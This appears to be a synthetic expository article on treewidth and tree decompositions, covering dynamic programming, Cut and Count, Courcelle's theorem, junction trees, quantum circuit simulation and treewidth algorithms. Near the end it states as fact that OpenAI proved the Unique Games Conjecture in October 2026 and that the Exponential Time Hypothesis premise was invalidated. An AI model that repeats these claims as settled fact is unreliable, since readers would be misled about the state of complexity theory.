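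Dechter and Pearl's *adaptive consistency* removes the variables from last to first in a chosen order. It replaces each variable with a constraint on its remaining neighbors that allows exactly the combinations of values that leave the removed variable at least one value. Freuder proved in 1990 that some order keeps the width at most $k$, even with these added constraints, exactly when the constraint graph is a partial $k$-tree, that is, has treewidth at most $k$.

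Adaptive consistency and tree clustering have the same worst-case bound. Dechter and Pearl expected adaptive consistency to find a single solution faster, because it discards impossible combinations while building the tables. Tree clustering is better for answering many different questions about the same problem, such as whether any solution makes G red. For this, messages should travel in both directions. Under the rule in lecture slides from UC Irvine (2022), a bag sends a message to a neighbour once it has received one from each of its other neighbours, so no root is necessary. After messages have crossed every separator in both directions, each bag's table and the messages it has received determine which of its rows occur in some complete solution.

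### Finding the best solution

The same method works when the task is to find the best solution instead of any solution. An *independent set* is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and finding a largest one is NP-hard in general. Each vertex has two possible values, in or out. For each assignment to the separator's vertices, a message now contains the largest number of vertices the solver can choose beyond the separator.

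In the nine-edge example, with {B, C, D} as the root again, the messages are:

| Message from | Assignment of the separator | Most vertices chosen beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | B and C both out | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | exactly one of B and C in | 0 |
| {F, G} | F out | 1 |
| {F, G} | F in | 0 |
| {D, E, F} | D out | 2 |
| {D, E, F} | D in | 1 |

B and C can't both be in, so the root has four permitted rows. If all three of its variables are out, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If only D is in, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and if only B or only C is in, it is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The largest independent sets therefore have three vertices, and each row gives one such set: AEG, ADG, BEG and CEG.

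Each table has at most $2^{w+1}$ rows. Giving the vertices different weights adds no rows, because the solver adds up weights instead of counting vertices. The method also finds the museum's smallest set of guards, since the junctions without a guard form an independent set.

### When the solution has to be connected

Checking a colouring or an independent set only requires looking at each vertex and its neighbours. Other problems, such as finding a Hamiltonian cycle, constrain the solution as a whole. A *Hamiltonian cycle* visits every vertex of a graph exactly once and returns to its start. The nine-edge example has none, because vertex G has only one edge. Adding the edge AG creates two, A–G–F–E–D–B–C–A and the same cycle with B and C swapped.

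Beyond a separator, a partial solution to this problem is a set of paths. A message has to include the possible pairings of the paths' endpoints as well as the number of cycle edges each separator vertex already has, because those numbers don't determine whether the paths will form a single cycle. Suppose the separator consists of P, Q, R and S, and each is the end of a path. If the paths on both sides connect P to Q and R to S, they form two separate cycles, but if those on one side connect P to R and Q to S instead, they form a single cycle. Four endpoints have three possible pairings, and 20 have 654,729,075.

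Other connectivity problems need more general *partitions*, which divide the chosen vertices of the separator into groups whose members are already connected to each other. In the *Steiner tree* problem, the task is to choose $k$ vertices that form a connected piece and include certain required vertices, called terminals. Twenty chosen vertices can be partitioned in about 52 trillion ways. The running time of the standard method grows like $w^{O(w)}$, faster than $c^w$ for any constant $c$.

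*Solving connectivity problems parameterized by treewidth in single exponential time* (Cygan, Nederlof and colleagues, 2011) avoids this with a technique called *Cut and Count*. Many researchers had thought it unavoidable because, for any two different partitions, some way of completing the solution works with one and fails with the other, so a message seemed to have to distinguish them all.

The method drops the requirement that the chosen set be connected. It labels each chosen vertex left or right so that no edge joins a left vertex to a right one, which means each connected piece lies entirely on one side. One fixed terminal is always on the left. If a set has $c$ pieces, the piece containing that terminal must be on the left and each of the others can be on either side, so there are $2^{c-1}$ ways to label the set. That number is 1 for a connected set and even for any other, so the disconnected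 sets cancel out when the solver counts all labelled sets modulo 2.

The messages now record whether each separator vertex is out, left or right, instead of recording partitions. This gives $3^s$ assignments, and the solver keeps a separate entry for each assignment and each number of vertices chosen so far. When it reaches an edge, it deletes the entries that put the edge's ends on opposite sides. When a vertex leaves the bags, the solver adds up the entries for that vertex's three possible states. Where two branches of the tree meet, it multiplies the entries that agree on the bag.

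One difficulty is that solutions can cancel each other, as in a small case on the nine-edge graph. Suppose A and D are the terminals and $k = 3$, so the solver has to add one vertex. Adding either B or C connects the terminals and gives one labelling. Adding either E or F leaves two pieces and gives two labellings, and adding G leaves three pieces and gives four. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 10, which is even although there are two solutions, because each solution contributes 1.

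To prevent this, the solver gives every vertex a random whole-number weight between 1 and twice the number of vertices (14 in this example), and counts the sets of each total weight separately. If B and C get different weights, which happens with probability 13/14, the two solutions fall into different counts and both counts are odd. In general, the lightest solution is unique with probability at least one half. An odd count proves that a solution exists, so the method never gives a false yes. It can miss a solution, but 20 independent runs reduce that chance to less than one in a million.

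Cut and Count solves Steiner tree in time $3^w$ and Hamiltonian cycle in time $4^w$, each multiplied by a polynomial in $n$. Cygan and colleagues couldn't make it work for packing as many separate cycles as possible into a graph. They gave evidence, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no method this fast exists for that problem.

A year later, Bodlaender, Cygan and colleagues (2012), in *Solving weighted and counting variants of connectivity problems parameterized by treewidth deterministically*, removed the randomness. Their *rank-based* method keeps partitions in the messages but throws most of them away. The three pairings of P, Q, R and S show why this is safe. Two pairings, one from each side, form a single cycle exactly when they differ. Write this as a table, with a 1 where the combination works:

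| | PQ, RS | PR, QS | PS, QR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PQ, RS** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **PR, QS** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **PS, QR** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If 1 + 1 counts as 0, the third row is the sum of the first two, so wherever it has a 1, at least one of the others does too. A solver that has found partial solutions with all three pairings can therefore drop the one with the third pairing. Whenever that one would complete a cycle with the other side, at least one of the remaining two would as well.

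The number of rows worth keeping is the table's *rank*, the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a sum of others. Cygan, Kratsch and Nederlof (2012) proved in *Fast Hamiltonicity checking via bases of perfect matchings* that the rank is at most $2^{t/2-1}$ for $t$ endpoints. With 20 endpoints, 512 pairings can replace all 654,729,075. Bodlaender and colleagues proved a bound of $2^s$ for the partitions of $s$ vertices. Their method also handles weighted problems, including the travelling salesman problem, in time linear in $n$ for fixed $w$. They used a different technique, based on determinants, to count solutions.

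So the algorithm can pass far fewer partial solutions from a child to its parent than the number of situations it might need to distinguish at the parent. It only has to pass enough that, in each situation, one of them will work if any partial solution does.

### Courcelle's theorem

Each of these problems needed its own tables. In 1990 Bruno Courcelle covered a very large class of problems at once by proving that any graph property expressible in *monadic second-order logic* takes linear time to decide on graphs of bounded treewidth. Formulas in this logic can refer to vertices, edges, and sets of vertices or edges, and can combine statements about them with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists".

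One such property is being colourable with three colours, which means there exist three sets of vertices such that every vertex is in one of them and no edge has both ends in the same set. Another is having a Hamiltonian cycle, which means there exists a set of edges such that every vertex has exactly two of them and every group of vertices, other than the empty set and the whole graph, has at least one of them leaving it. The logic can't compare the sizes of two sets, so the theorem doesn't cover colourings that use each colour equally often. A solver could still find one by adding a count of each colour to the messages, but those messages would grow with $n$.

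The theorem holds because the pieces of graph that can lie beyond a separator fall into finitely many types. Two pieces have the same type if swapping one for the other never changes whether the formula is true, whatever the rest of the graph is. A message therefore only has to contain the type. For three-colouring, the type depends only on which colourings of the separator extend to the piece beyond it. A separator of two vertices has nine colourings, so there are at most $2^9 = 512$ types, however many vertices the piece has.

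For formulas in general, the proof adds one quantifier ("for all" or "there exists") at a time. A formula without quantifiers checks a fixed list of basic facts, such as whether two named vertices share an edge, so it allows only finitely many types. When the proof adds "there exists a set X" to a formula with $t$ types, different choices of X may give the same piece different types under the original formula. The piece's new type depends only on which of these types are possible, so there are at most $2^t$ new types. This number is finite and doesn't depend on $n$, so the solver can prepare a fixed lookup table for combining the types of a bag's children and spend constant time on each bag.

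The constant in the running time can be extremely large because each quantifier can increase the number of types exponentially. Starting from two types, the bound rises over four quantifiers to 4, 16, 65,536 and finally $2^{65{,}536}$, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Many formulas need far fewer types, but unless P = NP, no method avoids such towers of exponentials for all formulas, even on trees. Bodlaender and colleagues report that practical evaluations of Courcelle's algorithm were discouraging even at small treewidth.

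Even three-colouring becomes awkward if a solver lists every type in advance. A separator of three vertices has 27 colourings, which give up to $2^{27}$ types, about 134 million. The ordinary algorithm passes on only the 27 entries for the piece of graph it has. Algorithm designers mostly use Courcelle's theorem to find out whether a linear-time method exists, then design the tables by hand.

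## Probabilistic inference along a tree decomposition

A solver that counts solutions can also compute probabilities. If the 24 colourings of the seven-variable example are equally likely, the chance that G is red is 8/24, because G is red in eight of them. Usually the possibilities are not equally likely, but the same tables and messages still work.

*Probabilistic inference* means using a model of many uncertain variables to compute a probability, such as the chance of a disease given some test results. A full list of probabilities for 100 yes-or-no variables would have $2^{100}$ entries, so the model has to represent them more compactly.

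### Probabilities as products of small tables

A *Markov random field* does this with *factors*. A factor is a table with a non-negative number for each assignment of values to a few variables that form a clique in the graph. The probability of a complete assignment is the product of its entries in all the factors, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constraint is a factor whose only entries are 0 and 1. In the colouring example, each of the nine edges has a factor that is 1 if the two colours differ and 0 if they match. The product is 1 for every permitted colouring and 0 for the rest, so the constant is the number of permitted colourings, 24.

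A *Bayesian network* uses arrows, which must not form a directed cycle. If an arrow goes from X to Y, X is a *parent* of Y. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete assignment. The colouring example fits this format too, if every edge points from the earlier letter to the later one. A has three possible colours. Given their parents' colours, B, E and G have two each, and C, D and F have one each. Every colouring therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24.

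The arrows don't show every dependency. Suppose a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. The two causes are independent, so no arrow joins them, but once the alarm has rung, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. The alarm's table also involves all three variables, so they must appear together in a bag. *Moralisation* therefore adds an edge between any two parents of the same variable ("marrying" them), then drops the directions of the arrows. The treewidth of a Bayesian network is the treewidth of the resulting *moral graph*.

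In the colouring network, parents of the same variable are already neighbours, so moralisation adds no edges. But when a symptom has 20 possible causes, moralisation turns a star of treewidth 1 into a clique of treewidth 20. De Campos (2010) notes in *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* that the input also grows in such cases. If the causes are yes-or-no variables, the symptom's table covers about a million combinations of their values.

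### Variable elimination

To find the chance of an observation by brute force, a solver would add up the probabilities of all complete assignments that agree with it. *Variable elimination* reorganises this sum. For each variable in turn, the solver multiplies the factors that mention it, adds up the result over the variable's values, and puts the new table back among the factors. Eliminating A from the colouring example gives a table over B and C:

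$$m(B,C) = \sum_A f(A,B)\,f(A,C)$$

The entry is 2 if B and C have the same colour and 1 if they differ. The factor for the edge BC later multiplies the 2 by 0. The other seven factors don't depend on A, so the solver can leave them outside the sum over A, using $ab + ac = a(b+c)$.

Each new table covers the eliminated variable's remaining neighbours, so the time and memory needed depend on the width of the elimination order. Dechter (2013) proves in *Bucket elimination*, first published in 1996, that both are linear in the number of variables and exponential only in this width. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) recommends checking the treewidth before resorting to approximate methods, since a model with very many variables may still allow exact inference.

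Observing a variable makes inference easier because the solver can substitute the observed value into each factor separately, without linking the variable's neighbours. In Dechter's six-variable example, observing one variable and processing it first leaves only tables over single variables, as if the graph were a tree.

Suppose we observe that G is red in the colouring example. With {B, C, D} as the root, the message about D is 2 for red and 1 each for green and blue, as before. Each colour of D appears in two permitted rows at the root, so the totals are 4, 2 and 2. D is therefore red with probability 4/8, or 1/2.

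### Junction trees and the second pass

Answering a question about another variable requires running variable elimination again with a different order. But the course notes *Junction tree algorithm* explain that the first run already produces many of the tables needed for the other questions.

Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, showed how to answer all these questions together. Their application was in electromyography, the study of muscles' electrical activity. Expert systems at the time generally handled uncertainty without probability theory, because exact calculations seemed infeasible on large networks. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter moralised the network and then built the bags as in tree clustering. The resulting tree of bags is called a *junction tree*. According to *Reduction of Computational Complexity in Bayesian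 Networks through Removal of Weak Dependencies* (2013), the name comes from Jensen, who also described a simple scheme of inward and outward messages.

In the inward pass, messages travel from the leaves to the root. In the outward pass, each bag sends a message back to each child. To compute it, the solver multiplies the bag's own factors by the messages from all its neighbours except that child, then sums out the variables that aren't in the separator. Including the child's message would count the same evidence twice.

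With G still red, the root's message to {A, B, C} has an entry of 2 when B and C are green and blue, in either order, because D must then be red. The entry is 1 for the other pairs of different colours. At {A, B, C}, the two rows in which A is red therefore have weight 2, and the other four have weight 1. The weights add up to 8, so A is red with probability 4/8.

After both passes, multiplying a bag's factors by its incoming messages gives a table proportional to the joint probabilities of its variables. The solver can then get each variable's probabilities from any bag that contains it. A tree with $N$ bags needs $2(N-1)$ messages, so finding the probabilities for every variable takes only about twice as much computation as finding them for one.

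### Changing the arithmetic

Solving a constraint problem takes the same steps as probabilistic inference, but with different operations. A row remains if its constraints *and* the incoming messages all permit it. A separator assignment is possible if one matching row *or* another remains. If multiplication replaces "and" and addition replaces "or", the same steps compute a count or a probability instead of searching for a solution.

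| Question | Combine tables with | Remove a variable with |
|---|---|---|
| Does a solution exist? | and | or |
| How many solutions are there, or how probable is an observation? | × | + |
| Which complete assignment is most probable? | × | maximum |
| How large is the largest independent set? | + | maximum |

In each row of the table, the first operation distributes over the second. For example, $a \cdot \max(b,c) = \max(ab, ac)$ when $a$ isn't negative. If each operation also gives the same result in any order, the pair forms a *commutative semiring*. *Revisiting Algebra and Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Ravanbakhsh and Greiner, 2014) uses this algebra to classify inference problems. In 2000, Srinivas Aji and Robert McEliece called the general scheme the generalized distributive law and showed that it includes methods for decoding error-correcting codes.

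Dechter's algorithm for finding the most probable assignment works like her algorithm for computing probabilities, except that it maximises instead of summing and then goes back through the variables to choose their values.

Researchers in several fields had arrived at the method under different names. *Variable Elimination* lists database queries, operations research, the analysis of family trees in genetics, and the Davis–Putnam procedure for satisfiability.

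### Questions about variables in different bags

The two passes don't directly give the probability that A and G have the same colour, because A and G share no bag. Each is red, green or blue with probability 1/3, but that would be true whether they always had the same colour or never did.

To answer the question, the solver can keep A in every bag on the way to G. The bags become {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D}, {A, D, E, F} and {A, F, G}, so the width rises from 2 to 3. Summing out the variables in between gives these tables in turn:

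| Table over | Entry if the colours match | Entry if they differ |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 2 | 0 |
| A and F | 0 | 2 |
| A and G | 4 | 2 |

A and G can match in three ways and differ in six, so they match in 3 × 4 = 12 colourings and differ in 6 × 2 = 12. The chance that they match is 12/24, or 1/2.

Alternatively, the solver can fix G to each colour in turn and compute A's distribution each time, which takes three runs but keeps the original bags. In the earlier run with G red, A had an even chance of being red, and the same holds for the other two colours.

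In a tree of agents, carrying A along would require an agent working on D, E and F to report on A, which appears in none of its own constraints. How well a problem divides therefore depends partly on the question being asked. Computing the joint probabilities of $k$ scattered variables may add up to $k$ variables to a bag, and the resulting table has $d^k$ entries.

### Mixing sums and maxima

Some questions require both summing and maximising. Suppose a machine has failed and there are three possible explanations. The first, with probability 0.4, is that the pump is broken and the sensor works. In the other two, which have probability 0.3 each, the pump works but the sensor has an electrical fault in one and a mechanical fault in the other. The most probable complete explanation includes a broken pump, but summing over the sensor's states gives a probability of 0.6 that the pump works.

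A *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) query finds the most probable values of some variables, here the pump, after summing over the others. The order matters. Summing over the sensor and then maximising over the pump gives 0.6. Maximising over the pump for each state of the sensor and then summing gives 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1, which isn't the probability of either state of the pump.

Variable elimination therefore has to sum out all the other variables before it maximises over any MAP variable, which rules out many good elimination orders. Park and Darwiche measured the effect on 100 random networks of 100 variables each in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011, first published 2004). Without the restriction, the widths they found ranged from 11 to 18, so the largest table had at most about 520,000 entries. With 25 MAP variables, the widths ranged from 22 to 34,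 and a table at width 34 has about 34 billion entries.

Park and Darwiche also proved that MAP is NP-hard on some networks of treewidth 2, so a better order can't solve the problem in general. Their proof takes $m$ clauses over $n$ true-or-false variables $X_1, \ldots, X_n$. The value of $S_0$ is the number of a clause chosen at random. Each later variable $S_i$ has parents $S_{i-1}$ and $X_i$, and records whether any of the first $i$ variables satisfies the chosen clause. If none does, $S_i$ also records the clause's number. Bags of the form $\{S_{i-1}, X_i, S_i\}$ cover the moral graph, so its treewidth is 2.

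If an assignment of the $X$ variables satisfies $k$ clauses, the probability of that assignment together with a satisfied clause at the end is $k/(m2^n)$. The most probable assignment therefore satisfies the most clauses, and finding it is NP-hard.

The difficulty is that a message can be long even when the separator is small. Suppose a separator consists of one yes-or-no variable that the parent will sum over. One choice of the MAP variables beyond it gives weights of 0.5 for yes and 0.1 for no, while another gives 0.2 and 0.3. Either choice could turn out better, depending on the rest of the network, so the message has to include both pairs. If the solver were maximising over the separator too, it could keep just the best weight for each value, 0.5 and 0.3. In Park and Darwiche's network, different assignments can leave different sets of clauses unsatisfied, and the number of such sets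 can grow exponentially.

De Campos proved that MAP remains NP-hard with only two values per variable at treewidth 2, and with at most five at treewidth 1. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on having variables with many values, like the $S_i$ in that network, which each have $m+1$. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves MAP in these cases, and this conclusion doesn't require the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Kwisthout (2015) cites a result that does require it, that ordinary inference is tractable only at low treewidth.

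De Campos's hardness proofs for variables with few values encode the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which requires very precise probabilities. But if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, his algorithm approximates the best probability to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. Kwisthout adds that exact MAP is tractable under these conditions if the most probable answer has a high probability.

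### Simulating quantum circuits

The same method lets ordinary computers simulate some quantum circuits. A quantum circuit applies a series of gates to quantum bits (qubits). Each possible output has a complex number called an *amplitude*, whose squared size is the output's probability. To calculate an amplitude, a computer takes each possible history of the qubits, multiplies together one entry from each gate's table, and adds up the products over all histories. As before, this is a sum of products, but the entries can be negative or complex, so histories can cancel out.

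Physicists call these tables *tensors*. *Contracting* two of them means multiplying them and summing over a shared index, which corresponds to eliminating a variable. Markov and Shi, in *Simulating quantum computation by contracting tensor networks*, proved that a circuit with $T$ gates and treewidth $w$ can be simulated in time polynomial in $T$ and exponential in $w$. So if a quantum computer can solve a problem in polynomial time but an ordinary computer can't, the quantum circuits for that problem must have treewidth that grows faster than $\log T$.

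Even a quantum circuit with few layers can have large treewidth. Markov and Shi used expanders to construct circuits only four layers deep, including the final measurement, whose treewidth is proportional to the number of qubits. Circuits with three layers and gates on at most two qubits can always be simulated in polynomial time. Large treewidth doesn't always make simulation hard, because circuits built from some restricted sets of gates are easy to simulate however the gates are connected.

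Boixo, Isakov and colleagues (2017), in *Simulation of low-depth quantum circuits as complex undirected graphical models*, used variable elimination on random circuits whose qubits form a rectangular grid. The treewidth of such a circuit grows at most in proportion to its depth times the grid's shorter side. On one workstation with 128 GB of memory, they calculated about a thousand output probabilities for a 10-by-11 grid at depth 19. Storing the full state of those 110 qubits would take $2^{110}$ numbers. They could not simulate a 7-by-7 grid at depth 40, although it has fewer than half as many qubits.

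Fixing some variables reduces the width, but each fixed yes-or-no variable doubles the number of runs. Google's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) describes a similar tradeoff. A server with 1.5 TB of memory could track the complete state of circuits with up to 37 qubits. For larger circuits, Google's team also used a method that splits the qubits into halves, simulates each half separately, and adds up the results over the possible histories of the gates between them. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of those gates.

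To check the quantum processor with less computation, Google's team also ran circuits without the gates that connect two halves of the chip. An ordinary computer can simulate each half of such a circuit separately. Removing only some of those gates leaves the halves weakly connected, and the resulting circuit is harder to simulate than two separate halves but still much easier than the full circuit.

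Google estimated in 2019 that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match its 53-qubit processor on the hardest circuits. In 2022 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang matched the processor in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. They cut some connections in the tensor network, which reduced the accuracy of the result, but it was still at least as accurate as the noisy quantum processor's. In December 2024 Google estimated that a supercomputer would need $10^{25}$ years to match its 105-qubit chip, Willow. Such estimates depend on the best contraction methods known at the time.

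## Finding a good decomposition, and the treewidth of real data

Every method so far needs a tree decomposition, or a good order for removing variables, before it can start. Computing treewidth is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best decomposition of every graph unless P = NP. Arnborg, Corneil and Proskurowski, who proved this hardness result, also gave an algorithm that decides whether a graph with $n$ vertices has treewidth at most $k$ in about $n^{k+2}$ steps. This is polynomial for each fixed $k$, but for 1,000 vertices and $k = 10$ it is about $10^{36}$ steps.

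### Linear time when treewidth is small

Robertson and Seymour found a way to keep $k$ out of the exponent of $n$. Their algorithm first computes a rough decomposition of width at most $4k+3$, then uses dynamic programming over it to look for one of width $k$. In 1993 Bodlaender replaced the first step with a recursion, which made the algorithm linear in $n$ for fixed $k$.

The algorithm looks for a large *matching*, a set of edges that share no endpoints, and contracts all of them, which can't raise the treewidth. It solves the smaller graph recursively, then splits each merged vertex back into two. This at most doubles the size of each bag, so a decomposition of width $k$ becomes one of width at most $2k+1$. Dynamic programming over this decomposition either finds one of width $k$ or proves that none exists. If the graph has no large matching, a different step shrinks it. Every round removes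 at least a fixed fraction of the vertices, so the graph sizes shrink geometrically and the total work is proportional to $n$.

The algorithm runs in $2^{O(k^3)} \cdot n$ time. Even if the constant in the exponent were 1, a treewidth of 10 would multiply the work by $2^{1000}$, so hardly anyone uses it as it stands.

### Splitting the largest bag

A decomposition slightly wider than necessary is often good enough, although the tables grow exponentially with the excess width. Korhonen (2021), in *A Single-Exponential Time 2-Approximation Algorithm for Treewidth*, gave an algorithm that, in $2^{O(k)} \cdot n$ steps, either finds a decomposition of width at most $2k+1$ or determines that the treewidth is more than $k$.

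It relies on *balanced separators*. If a graph has treewidth at most $k$, then for any set $W$ of its vertices, removing some set $X$ of at most $k+1$ vertices leaves pieces that each contain at most half of $W$. A walk through the bags of a decomposition of width $k$ finds $X$. The walk starts at any bag, and if removing that bag leaves a piece with more than half of $W$, it moves to the next bag in the direction of that piece. It never turns back, because two separate pieces can't both contain more than half of $W$, so it must stop at a bag that serves as $X$.

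The algorithm itself doesn't have a decomposition of width $k$. It starts from a wider one and repeats the following steps:

1. Take the largest bag, $W$. If it has at most $2k+2$ vertices, stop.
2. Otherwise, look for a set $X$ whose removal divides the graph into three parts with no edges between them, such that $X$ together with any one part's share of $W$ is smaller than $W$. If there is none, the treewidth is more than $k$.
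3. Replace $W$ with a bag containing $X$, joined to three bags that each contain $X$ and one part's share of $W$. Divide the rest of the decomposition among the three parts in the same way.

If the treewidth is at most $k$, step 2 always succeeds. We can start with a balanced separator and repeatedly combine the two pieces with the smallest shares of $W$ until three parts remain, none with more than half of $W$. Each new bag then has at most $|W|/2 + k + 1$ vertices, which is less than $|W|$ whenever $|W| \geq 2k+3$. Korhonen chooses the smallest possible $X$, and among those the one closest to $W$ in the tree, and proves that no other bag grows with this choice.

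On the nine-edge example with $k = 2$, the algorithm could start from a single bag with all seven vertices, which is just large enough to guarantee a split. Removing D leaves {A, B, C} and {E, F, G}, and the third part is empty. The new bags are {A, B, C, D} and {D, E, F, G}, joined through {D}. Each has four vertices, so the algorithm stops at width 3. This is one more than the treewidth and within the guaranteed bound of 5.

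*An Improved Parameterized Algorithm for Treewidth* (Korhonen and Lokshtanov, 2022) extends the same idea to compute exact treewidth. Its algorithm replaces the largest bag with a small tree of smaller bags that together cover its vertices, rather than splitting the bag around a single separator. This takes $2^{O(k^2)} \cdot n^4$ steps, the first improvement in the dependence on $k$ since 1991. A variant finds a decomposition whose width is within any chosen percentage of the best.

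| Algorithm | Width it finds for treewidth $w$ | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Arnborg, Corneil and Proskurowski | $w$ | $n^{w+2}$ |
| Robertson and Seymour's first step | $4w+3$ | $3^{3w} \cdot n^2$ |
| Bodlaender | $w$ | $2^{O(w^3)} \cdot n$ |
| Korhonen | $2w+1$ | $2^{O(w)} \cdot n$ |
| Korhonen and Lokshtanov | $w$ | $2^{O(w^2)} \cdot n^4$ |

The notation $2^{O(w)}$ can hide a large base. *Optimized 2-Approximation of Treewidth* (2024) puts the factor in Korhonen's running time at $1782^w$ and reduces it to $81^w$. At treewidth 10, the worst-case bound on this factor is still about $10^{19}$.

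In July 2026, Korhonen, Lokshtanov and Saurabh showed in *Courcelle's Theorem in Truly Linear FPT* how to compute the exact treewidth in time proportional to the size of the graph *plus* a function of $w$, rather than multiplied by such a function. Their algorithm outputs the treewidth without an optimal decomposition, because writing one down can take too long. For example, a long grid with $w$ rows and $n$ columns has about $wn$ vertices, but the bags of any optimal decomposition have a total size of at least about $w^2n$.

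### What polynomial time can achieve

All these algorithms take exponential time if the treewidth grows with the graph. Feige, Hajiaghayi and Lee's algorithm has the best known guarantee among those that run in polynomial time on every graph. It finds a decomposition of width $O(w\sqrt{\log w})$. For graphs that exclude some fixed minor, *A c^k n 5-Approximation Algorithm for Treewidth* (2013) notes that the same work gives an approximation ratio that doesn't grow with $w$.

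Bonnet (2024) proved in *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* that approximating treewidth within a factor of 1.00005 is NP-hard. For a long time before that, nobody could rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates treewidth as closely as desired, even assuming P ≠ NP.

Bonnet turns a 3-SAT formula into a graph made of three cliques with some edges between them. The first clique has a block of vertices for each variable being true, and the second has a block for each variable being false. Every vertex in a variable's true block is joined to every vertex in its false block. The third clique has seven vertices per clause, one for each assignment to the clause's three variables that satisfies the clause. Each of these vertices is joined to the three blocks that match its assignment.

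Every clique fits into a single bag, and Bonnet shows that some best decomposition has three branches, each ending in a bag that contains one of the cliques. The bag where the branches meet must contain at least one end of every edge between different cliques, as in the museum's guard problem. So for each variable it must contain the whole "true" block or the whole "false" block, which amounts to choosing a value. If the chosen values satisfy a clause, all the outside neighbours of one of the clause's seven vertices are already in the bag, so the bag need not contain that vertex. The more clauses an assignment satisfies, the smaller the bag can be. Closely estimating the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied together is NP-hard, so closely estimating the treewidth is NP-hard too.

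A factor of 1.00005 allows an error of only five at a treewidth of 100,000. Bonnet also proved that exact computation takes time exponential in $n$ under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the premise of that argument was invalidated in October 2026.

In 2014, Wu, Austrin, Pitassi and Liu proved a stronger result, which rules out every constant factor if the *small set expansion hypothesis* is true. The hypothesis is, roughly, that it is NP-hard to tell graphs where some small set of vertices has few edges leaving it from graphs where every small set has many.

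The small set expansion hypothesis is closely related to the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, that conjecture implies that many optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does. According to Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani (2010), in *Reductions Between Expansion Problems*, the small set expansion hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture and is equivalent to a version of it restricted to instances that meet an extra condition on expansion. The proof doesn't settle treewidth, because the unrestricted conjecture isn't known to imply the restricted one.

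Other work from that month does not change what is known about computing treewidth. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has no heading on it, although one covers the hardness of finding sparse cuts, a related problem. *Greedy Region Growing* (Anand, 2026) improves the approximation ratios for pathwidth and treedepth to $O(\log n)$, but still treats small set expansion as an assumption. So, assuming only P ≠ NP, no one has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm that always comes within a factor of, say, two of the true treewidth.

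### Greedy orders

In practice, people mostly use simple rules that build a removal order one vertex at a time. *Min-degree* always removes a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours. *Min-fill* removes a vertex whose removal adds the fewest edges. The rules can differ on a vertex with ten neighbours that are all joined to each other, which min-fill removes at once but min-degree may leave until later. Removing it at once is the right choice because the vertex and its neighbours form a clique, so they must share a bag anyway.

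The nine-edge example is chordal, so at every stage some vertex can go without adding an edge, and min-fill finds the optimal width of 2. With the tenth edge, AG, the rule has to make real choices:

| Vertex | Neighbours | Edges its removal would add |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, G | 2 |
| B | A, C, D | 1 |
| C | A, B, D | 1 |
| D | B, C, E, F | 4 |
| E | D, F | 0 |
| F | D, E, G | 2 |
| G | A, F | 1 |

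Min-fill removes E first. B, C, F and G then tie, since removing any one of them would add one edge. If it picks B, it adds AD, and C can then be removed without adding an edge. The remaining vertices form the cycle A–D–F–G, and removing A adds DG and leaves a triangle. B had three neighbours when it was removed and no other vertex had more, so the width is 3, which is the treewidth. Every way of breaking the ties gives 3 here, but on larger graphs neither rule guarantees the smallest width.

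A greedy order only gives an upper bound. A graph of treewidth $w$ always has a vertex with at most $w$ neighbours, since the best removal order has to start with one. The same holds for each of its minors, so the smallest number of neighbours of any vertex in a minor is a lower bound on $w$. A common heuristic repeatedly contracts an edge at the vertex with the fewest neighbours and records the largest such bound. On the ten-edge graph it can find the $K_4$ minor again, which gives a lower bound of 3, equal to the upper bound.

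### Exact solvers

For a long time, exact solvers could solve only very small graphs. *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)* (Maniu, Senellart and Jog, 2019) cites a 2012 paper in which the largest graph solved had 40 vertices. PACE, a programming competition for parameterized algorithms, had treewidth tracks in 2016 and 2017, and the solvers written for it could solve much larger graphs. One by Hisao Tamaki solved all 100 public instances of the 2017 exact track, many of which had well over 100 vertices.

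Tamaki built on an algorithm by Bouchitté and Todinca that works through a graph's *potential maximal cliques*, the sets of vertices that can be bags in a decomposition with no unnecessary edges. *Fast and Practical Single-Exponential Algorithms for Branchwidth* (2026) notes that the original algorithm's running time depends essentially on how many such sets the graph has. Tamaki's version saves work by generating only the pieces of the graph that have a decomposition of the target width, building each from smaller ones. Its speed therefore depends on the structure of the particular graph, which the worst-case bounds do not reflect.

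### Measured treewidths

Maniu and colleagues estimated the treewidth of 25 real datasets, with between about 2,000 and 8 million vertices. Exact computation was infeasible, so they used the greedy rules for upper bounds and similar heuristics for lower bounds, allowing at least two weeks per dataset. Min-fill usually found the smallest widths, but min-degree came close and was at least ten times faster. On some of the largest graphs, only min-degree finished, and on four, min-degree also ran out of time.

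| Network | Vertices | Edges | Treewidth at least | Treewidth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, western US | 4,941 | 6,594 | 10 | 18 |
| European royal families | 3,007 | 4,862 | 11 | 24 |
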